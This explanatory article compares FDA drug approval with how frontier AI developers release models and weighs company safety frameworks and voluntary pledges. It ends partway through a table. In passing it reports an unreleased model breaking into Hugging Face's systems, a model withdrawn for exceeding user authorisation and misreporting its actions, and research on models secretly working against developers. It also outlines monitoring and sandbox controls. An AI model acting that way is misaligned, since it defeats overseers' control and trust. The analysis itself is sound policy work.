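# Corporate AI safety commitments and proposals for a drug-agency-style regulator of AI developers

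## How a drug is approved and how an AI model is released

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. The few companies that train them mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready for the public. Many publish a safety framework that describes how they will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons, but few laws require them to follow it.

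Critics expect AI companies to drop their safety commitments once keeping them becomes expensive. Some want a government agency that can keep a frontier model off the market until the developer has shown that it is safe enough. They usually point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve a new medicine before anyone may sell it.

### One medicine at the FDA

Makena, a drug for pregnant women who had already had one premature birth, went through even the last stage of the process, withdrawal. The FDA approved it in 2011 and withdrew the approval in 2023.

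Before giving an experimental drug to people, a company must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The application includes results from animal studies, manufacturing details, trial plans and any earlier data from humans. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, testing may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops the research. The agency can also impose a hold later, for instance if the drug is found to put volunteers at unreasonable risk. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on how to improve a trial.

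Trials then run in phases, each larger than the last. The FDA's guide gives these typical figures:

| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose can the body tolerate? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | What are the side effects, and does it seem to work? | About 33% |
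| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit a specific group of patients? | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | What did the earlier trials miss? | – |

Multiplying the three rates gives a drug that enters Phase 1 roughly a 6 or 7 percent chance of getting through Phase 3.

To sell the drug, the company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective, a standard Congress set by statute. This means evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would allow qualified experts to fairly conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Without that comparison, the drug would seem to have helped patients who would have recovered anyway.

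For decades the FDA normally asked for two pivotal trials. Prasad and Makary (2026) give the statistical reason in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. At the usual threshold, a single trial of a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that two independent trials would both show one is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000.

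Prasad and Makary, both FDA officials when they wrote, nevertheless announced that one trial would become the default. They argued that drug makers now understand far better how a drug works before they test it, so other evidence, such as laboratory work on the drug's mechanism or results from related drugs, can replace the second trial. They also wanted to save companies money, since one such late-stage trial can cost 30 million to 150 million dollars. The agency put the policy into draft guidance in June 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the statute did not change and already allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The FDA can still demand a second trial, and the draft includes a warning that the 2.5 percent threshold may be too lax for a drug that seemed unlikely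 to work before it was tested.

After finishing its trials, the company files a new drug application, which must include a proposed label and every study the company has run. If the file is complete, the review team has 6 to 10 months to reach a decision, according to FDA's *Step 4*. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each examine their own part of the data, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or missing results. A senior official then makes the decision, sometimes after a public meeting of outside advisers. The company bears the burden of proof throughout. The agency must refuse a drug if the tests fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell.

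Every drug has side effects, so "safe" is relative. Under the June 2026 draft of FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, the test is whether the benefits outweigh the risks under the conditions of use on the label. The approval therefore covers the drug only for the patients and at the dose on the label. The company may not advertise it for anything else, although doctors may prescribe it more widely.

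The FDA approved Makena through a faster route, accelerated approval. The evidence was a placebo-controlled trial of 463 women, a figure from *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, an article by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The trial showed an effect on an intermediate endpoint, meaning a result reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. In return for early approval, the FDA required the company to run a confirmatory study while the drug was on sale.

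The FDA keeps every approved drug under some form of post-market surveillance, monitoring it after approval with the power to restrict or withdraw it. Trials of a few thousand people can miss rare side effects, so doctors and manufacturers report problems through a system called MedWatch, and the FDA set up another, Sentinel, to search health records and insurance claims for warning signs. The FDA also inspects factories and can shut one down. A company that wants to change a drug's formulation, label or dosage strength generally needs FDA approval again, according to FDA's *Step 5*.

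Withdrawing a drug is slower than refusing one. The FDA has to notify the company and offer it a hearing, although the head of the health department can suspend approval at once if the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health. In 2019 a larger trial of Makena found no benefit for mothers or babies (Axios, *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment*, 2023). FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, the manufacturer fought it, and the hearing took place in October 2022. The commissioner and the chief scientist ended the approval in April 2023, and doctors had been able to prescribe the drug for the more than three years since the trial.

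### How the FDA got these powers

Congress built this system over more than half a century in response to deaths and scandals. At first, sellers could put almost anything in food and medicine. Congress passed a law on food and drug labelling in 1906, after a government chemist tested preservatives on volunteers and campaigned on the results. The government could act against offenders only after they had sold their products. Javorsky gives an example in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*: Clark Stanley sold "snake oil" across the country. In 1916, government chemists found that it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a fine of 20 dollars.

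In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress responded by passing the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a similar system for AI, the act gave the FDA only 60 days to object and no means of testing whether a drug worked.

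Thalidomide led to the next change. A German company had sold it since 1957 as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness, and it was on the market in dozens of countries when the application reached Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, in 1960. Despite heavy pressure, Kelsey refused to approve it because the applicant had not supplied adequate evidence of safety. Reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe in 1961, and Javorsky puts the number of children harmed at 10,000 or more. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove, with well-controlled studies, that a drug is effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA 180 days to decide, required companies to report side effects, and made informed consent a condition of trials.

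### One frontier model on its way to the public

No statute sets out a comparable process for AI models, but developers follow a broadly similar one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages, which often overlap.

The first big investment is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model a very large quantity of text, images and other data, and the model gradually picks up the patterns in it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The company's management decides whether to spend the money, and in the United States it doesn't need any agency's approval.

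Pre-training produces a base model, which the developer then refines in post-training. Researchers train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their own specification.

A developer's engineers and researchers can use a model well before the public hears of it, often to write code or run experiments. This is called internal deployment. The developer decides when it starts and how much access the model gets.

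Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before people outside the company use it. Company teams look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and try to get past the model's safeguards. A company's safety framework often sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability meant to trigger stronger protections. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some companies also let outside testers, called external evaluators, examine a model. Britain has a government institute for this purpose, but when Javorsky wrote, it had no authority to audit companies and depended on their agreeing to take part.

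Before release, the developer builds the model into a usable system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers often start with a limited preview for a small group of chosen customers and use what they learn to fix faults. The general release comes when the company's leaders judge the system ready. Customers reach it through an app, or through an interface that lets other companies build products on it. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run the model.

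Governments have begun to intervene at this last step. A 2026 commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes government vetting of AI, describes two U.S. cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks because of safety concerns and export controls, and returned with new restrictions. OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. An executive order had set up a process for evaluating frontier models. Cato concedes that the order did not formally create an FDA for AI, but argues that it may have in practice.

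After release, developers collect feedback and keep changing the product by fine-tuning the model, connecting it to new sources of information and adjusting its filters. Developers normally decide on these updates too.

### Approval, licensing, audit and liability

Much of the confusion in debates about an FDA for AI comes from the word "licence", which people use for several different arrangements. Approval regulation is a rule that nobody may sell a product until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence about it. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* defines it as requiring both a minimum set of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on them. *Certified Safe* also includes cases where a firm needs approval even to develop the product.

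A company licence gives permission to the firm as a whole. A regulator that licenses a bank examines its finances and managers, and the bank can then open millions of accounts without seeking approval for each one. Similarly, a licensed AI developer could release several models under one licence, and could lose the right to release any of them if it broke the rules.

In an audit, someone outside the firm checks its models, records or controls against a standard and reports the result. The auditor usually cannot stop a sale, which takes a regulator, customer or insurer with the power to act on the report.

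Under liability law, an injured person can sue, and a court can make the company pay damages. Nobody has to examine the product beforehand, so the system relies on companies being careful because they want to avoid paying.

Proposals often mix these tools. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a new agency should license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. The testimony appears in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. The FDA's system is also a mixture, since drug companies remain liable for harm after the agency approves their products.

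### Where the two processes differ

The FDA's control over a drug starts before the first volunteer takes a dose, but an AI developer's staff can use a new frontier model without any regulator's permission, and the public may not know the model exists.

If the FDA cannot tell whether a drug is safe, the law requires it to refuse approval. In 2025, by contrast, several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

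A drug company has to prove a benefit, and the FDA weighs that benefit against the risks of one labelled use. AI developers do not have to prove a particular benefit before they release a frontier model. People can also use the same model for many purposes, such as summarising a contract, writing software or discussing their symptoms.

Bringing a new drug to market takes well over seven years on average, according to Prasad and Makary, while a developer can pre-train an AI model in months. After approval, a drug's formulation stays the same unless the FDA accepts a change, but a developer can alter a model after release without a new application.

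Removing a product from use also works differently. The FDA can withdraw a drug against the manufacturer's wishes, but it must first give the manufacturer notice and a hearing, and in Makena's case some of the supply was already with pharmacies and patients. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer at once. If the developer has published the weights, other people have copies that neither it nor a regulator has a practical way to collect.

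## The case for rules that companies set for themselves

No agency decides when a frontier model is ready for release, so developers have written most of the rules themselves. How much people should rely on those rules depends partly on what they contain.

Most safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, we will take these measures". A developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and how it would respond, so it doesn't have to settle these questions in the week before a launch. It also avoids paying for heavy precautions on models that are too weak to need them.

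### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with its model GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI set its own rules in the *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety framework, which has two capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also promises safeguards during the development of a model that reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release it.

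A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

In August, after preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability, without waiting for proof. A test shows what a model did on one occasion, and someone with better tools might get more out of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, therefore treats a test result as the least a model can do. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes counted a threshold as crossed because it could not show otherwise.

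OpenAI then tightened its internal security. It had a second reason to do so, since another of its unreleased models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A significant number of other jobs also waited until engineers moved them to better-protected computers.

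OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. Automated classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token, the small chunk of text a model produces in one step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert points to a serious breach and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

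OpenAI then had to decide whether to release Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. By this point the test results were no longer ambiguous. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and its predecessor scored 78.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. During testing, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them.

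On 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it was and announced Astra's release. The public version reviews code for weaknesses but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack. OpenAI had said it would first open the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers.

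The framework's most serious threshold made OpenAI spend money, delay research and restrict Astra, as the framework requires, but it did not keep Astra off the market. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient, and the framework gives no number that an outsider could use to check that judgment.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. The company dropped this stricter promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026.

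The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, now separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

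| If AI systems can… | Anthropic plans to… | Every frontier developer should make a strong argument that… |
|---|---|---|
| significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | keep or improve its current filters, access controls and defences against theft | individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
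| replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | apply those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | the same holds even for well-funded groups |
| plausibly carry out sabotage, because people rely on them and give them wide access | publish what it knows about their abilities, tendencies and monitoring | they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
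| automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, starting with AI research | log and analyse all critical AI development, and fund ambitious security projects | neither state-backed attackers, nor company insiders, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

In the right-hand column, developers are asked for arguments and can choose their own controls. Anthropic says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. It also admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

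The threshold for automated research matters most because several of Anthropic's firmest promises apply only to models that cross it, which the policy calls "highly capable". A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing grows 9-fold a year, so progress has doubled if a single year brings about the 81-fold growth that would normally take two.

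The July version narrowed this second route. If AI tools sped up research dramatically but something else slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. This is because it is looking for runaway acceleration, and a steady pace might continue.

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every publicly released model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. In each report, the company has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and judge whether the benefits justify it. If it argues that going ahead is acceptable partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to compare itself with its competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. The board and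 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve any report that relies on this argument. For other reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision.

Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge it. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review.

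The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving security and safeguards. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade its progress in public and try not to weaken goals simply because it is going to miss them. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of changes that it had met two goals by April, launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

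Anthropic's remaining commitments to pause are in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

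None of these clauses requires Anthropic to wait if a close competitor is careless, a situation the company thinks likely enough to prepare for. It says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the choice to its managers at the time.

### OpenAI's three layers of documents

OpenAI has kept thresholds that trigger required safeguards but has left itself room to change them. Its Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Decoder reported that the 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The thresholds were still in use in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra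 and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it includes harmful manipulation, which the European code also lists. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

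If OpenAI considers a model's remaining risk unacceptable, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why, including foreseeable circumstances in which the reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI reassesses the framework at least once a year and publishes material changes within 30 days. The wording on outside experts is weaker, since OpenAI only "may" consult them. On publishing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond the law in places.

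In September 2026 OpenAI added rules for the period before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long relied on such arguments. Full safety cases remain an aspiration for frontier AI. Each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed, and OpenAI concedes that this makes it hard to match the rigour of nuclear engineers.

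OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model runs in a sealed environment without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the environment's isolation. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before staff use a model widely, OpenAI tests whether it acts as intended, and then monitors it closely. The company adds further protections against misuse for public release.

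OpenAI has already held a model back for reasons of this kind. In late September it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or telling them what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released a replacement nearly two months later, while in a close commercial race with Anthropic. The decision to scrap the release is stronger evidence for self-regulation than anything in the documents, though OpenAI made it after a summer of embarrassing incidents and while politicians were watching.

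### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers use the same basic method with different triggers. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and also addresses models that might resist human control. Early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before public release and, for the most advanced abilities in AI research, before large-scale use by its own staff.

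Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 based the company's decisions on how much a model would contribute to a particular disaster, such as an engineered disease outbreak. If the model would help significantly but not enough to make the disaster possible, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the disaster, Meta would stop development.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, chose numbers in its August 2025 framework. For example, its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biological and chemical weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. An outsider could check such figures more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But they measure how the model behaves with its safeguards on, so they give little information about what it could do if someone removed them, and a model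 could meet the honesty standard while lying 49 percent of the time.

### Promises about research, staff and outside access

Companies also make promises about safety spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Critics dispute whether it did. In August 2026 it said it would devote more computing power to understanding how its systems reason, but gave no figure. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies started an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers in 2023 with a little over 10 million dollars, a small fraction of what one leading system costs to develop.

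Anthropic's commitments to its staff are more specific. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. Anthropic promises to protect employees who make reports and not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report unredacted. Anthropic also plans to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but the firm won't judge whether the models are safe.

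For much of this period, outside testers saw little more than a nearly finished model. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI systems. Depending on the task, they can see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers involved. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

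*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi considers the arrangement valuable but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

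### Joint pledges

Companies have also made promises together, usually at a government's invitation. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, publish the limits of their systems, and research risks to society. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, as summarized in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, describes the company's progress as of that October, when it was already working on the Preparedness Framework.

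The commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported the company's progress on its promises from Seoul and the earlier summit in Britain.

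The newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, concerns controls and audits. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not break into computer systems.
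2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company puts problems right.

The accord created no new law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they have no common auditor and no single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on holding models back, because none of its four layers includes a threshold at which a company must do so. It is stronger on checking, because Seoul did not require every company to bring in an outside auditor.

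OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds as well. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek). Their main argument is that common standards would keep a cautious company from falling behind a careless one. OpenAI had paused training of its strongest models that autumn at some cost, without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

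The main difficulty is agreeing on a measure. OpenAI prefers to combine perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are difficult to compare between companies. They also miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI published its own scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

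### Why defenders would rely on the companies

Defenders of self-regulation often argue first that companies can change their own rules quickly. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and some of the changes fixed problems that appeared only in use. The original policy called for a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic found that this deadline led its teams to test frequently but less well, and lengthened the interval to six months. After the February 2026 rewrite, readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI's abilities or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic had clarified the phrase by early April.

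Companies can revise their own rules faster than Congress can change a law. Congress took 24 years to add proof of effectiveness to the FDA's original test of safety. This comparison slightly overstates the companies' advantage, since an agency can also change its practice without a new law, as the FDA did when it made one trial the default. And a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can improve one. To guard against this, Anthropic requires its board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. These requirements prevent secret changes, but the board could still approve a bad one.

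Developers also know more about their models than anyone else. They have the training data, the intermediate versions and the staff who trained the model, and they can see how it behaves in internal deployment. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. A government agency that had to write tests into its rules would have the same problem, with less information and probably fewer specialists.

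This is a good reason to let developers design the tests, but a weaker one to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears much of the risk and the company earns the revenue. The companies partly agree. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Outside evaluators working at OpenAI could give people outside the company some of the necessary knowledge, as long as OpenAI continues to let the evaluators in.

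Good practice can also spread without anyone ordering it. METR proposed responsible scaling policies, Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The Seoul commitments then turned the practice into a joint promise. Similarly, in 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Companies have reasons to copy each other because they compete for staff and customers who care about safety, and none wants to look more careless than the others.

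Companies can also follow each other in loosening their rules. OpenAI has the option to adjust its requirements when a competitor is less careful, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what others do, so each company's precautions depend on those of its competitors. Defenders of voluntary rules can reply that a promise no competitor shares would not last long anyway, and that an honest conditional promise is better than an unconditional one that the company will abandon under pressure. This is reasonable, but it implies that voluntary rules are least dependable when competition is fiercest.

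Voluntary promises can also become a model for law. GovAI says that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers could see which rules companies were able to follow, and could require the rest of the industry to adopt them. The signatories of the White House accord wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

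Defenders of self-regulation can present it as a way to try out rules before making them compulsory, without claiming that it is enough by itself. The difficulty is that companies write the first draft of the rules. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet that requirement, and it set the framework's risk levels itself.

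## The case that deployment gives developers a lead in safety

Companies also defend writing their own rules by pointing to what they learn once people use their models. OpenAI releases models in steps, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Before each new step, it improves its safeguards using deployment data, meaning records of how a model behaves and what people do with it.

People who make this argument often treat three claims as one. The most modest is that usage data makes products better. Companies act on this when they ask users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of these feedback buttons, describes how OpenAI used ChatGPT users' complaints about false answers, along with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models. These models score another model's answers during training. GPT-4 then made things up less often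 than GPT-3.5. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes user feedback as a cheap supplement to companies' own limited testing.

OpenAI also makes a stronger claim, that deployment teaches a company about failures and misuse that outsiders cannot see. A researcher without a popular product does not learn how hundreds of millions of people try to use one.

The most ambitious claim is that the companies are therefore better judges of safety than a regulator. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came close to it in 2023. According to Hetzner's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023), Schmidt believed that nobody outside the industry knew enough to set "reasonable boundaries". Futurism quotes him as adding, "There's no one in the government who could get it right." Schmidt was talking about technical expertise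 in general, which would include usage data. Two years later Sam Altman told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. Users' ratings may make a chatbot better at recipes without revealing anything about whether it could help someone make biological weapons. A company may know more than anyone else about its model's failures and still have commercial reasons to release it.

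### Why OpenAI expects each model to prepare it for the next

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive suddenly, with AI going straight from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, developers would learn little about the strong system from working with weaker ones. They could only practice for it by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they looked.

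In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI said it now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Because each system resembles the next, it argued, the best way to make the next one safe is to study how people use and misuse the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly argues that a company that releases weaker versions first will less often have only "one shot to get it right".

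This argument requires more than gradual progress. The next model's failures also have to resemble the current model's, or studying the current model won't help. The failures have to be small enough for the company and everyone else to recover from, and the company has to notice and fix them before it releases a stronger model. OpenAI accepts part of this, calling lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones, particularly when the training method changes.

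OpenAI's second reason for releasing models gradually is that society needs time to adapt. Schools, employers and lawmakers can react to a moderately capable model before a very capable one arrives. This reason would hold even if OpenAI learned nothing from its users, and a regulator could also arrange gradual release.

### Why some failures appear only after release

The best argument for learning from deployment is statistical. Suppose a model fails in a certain way with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of *n* independent uses without that failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

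If a failure happens once in a million uses, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the developer then releases the model and people use it 100 million times, the failure will happen about 100 times.

The same formula shows how little a clean test result proves. Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and sees no failures. Statisticians usually take the highest failure rate *p* reasonably compatible with this result to be the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

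| Tests or uses | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure | Highest plausible rate if no failure appears |
|---|---|---|
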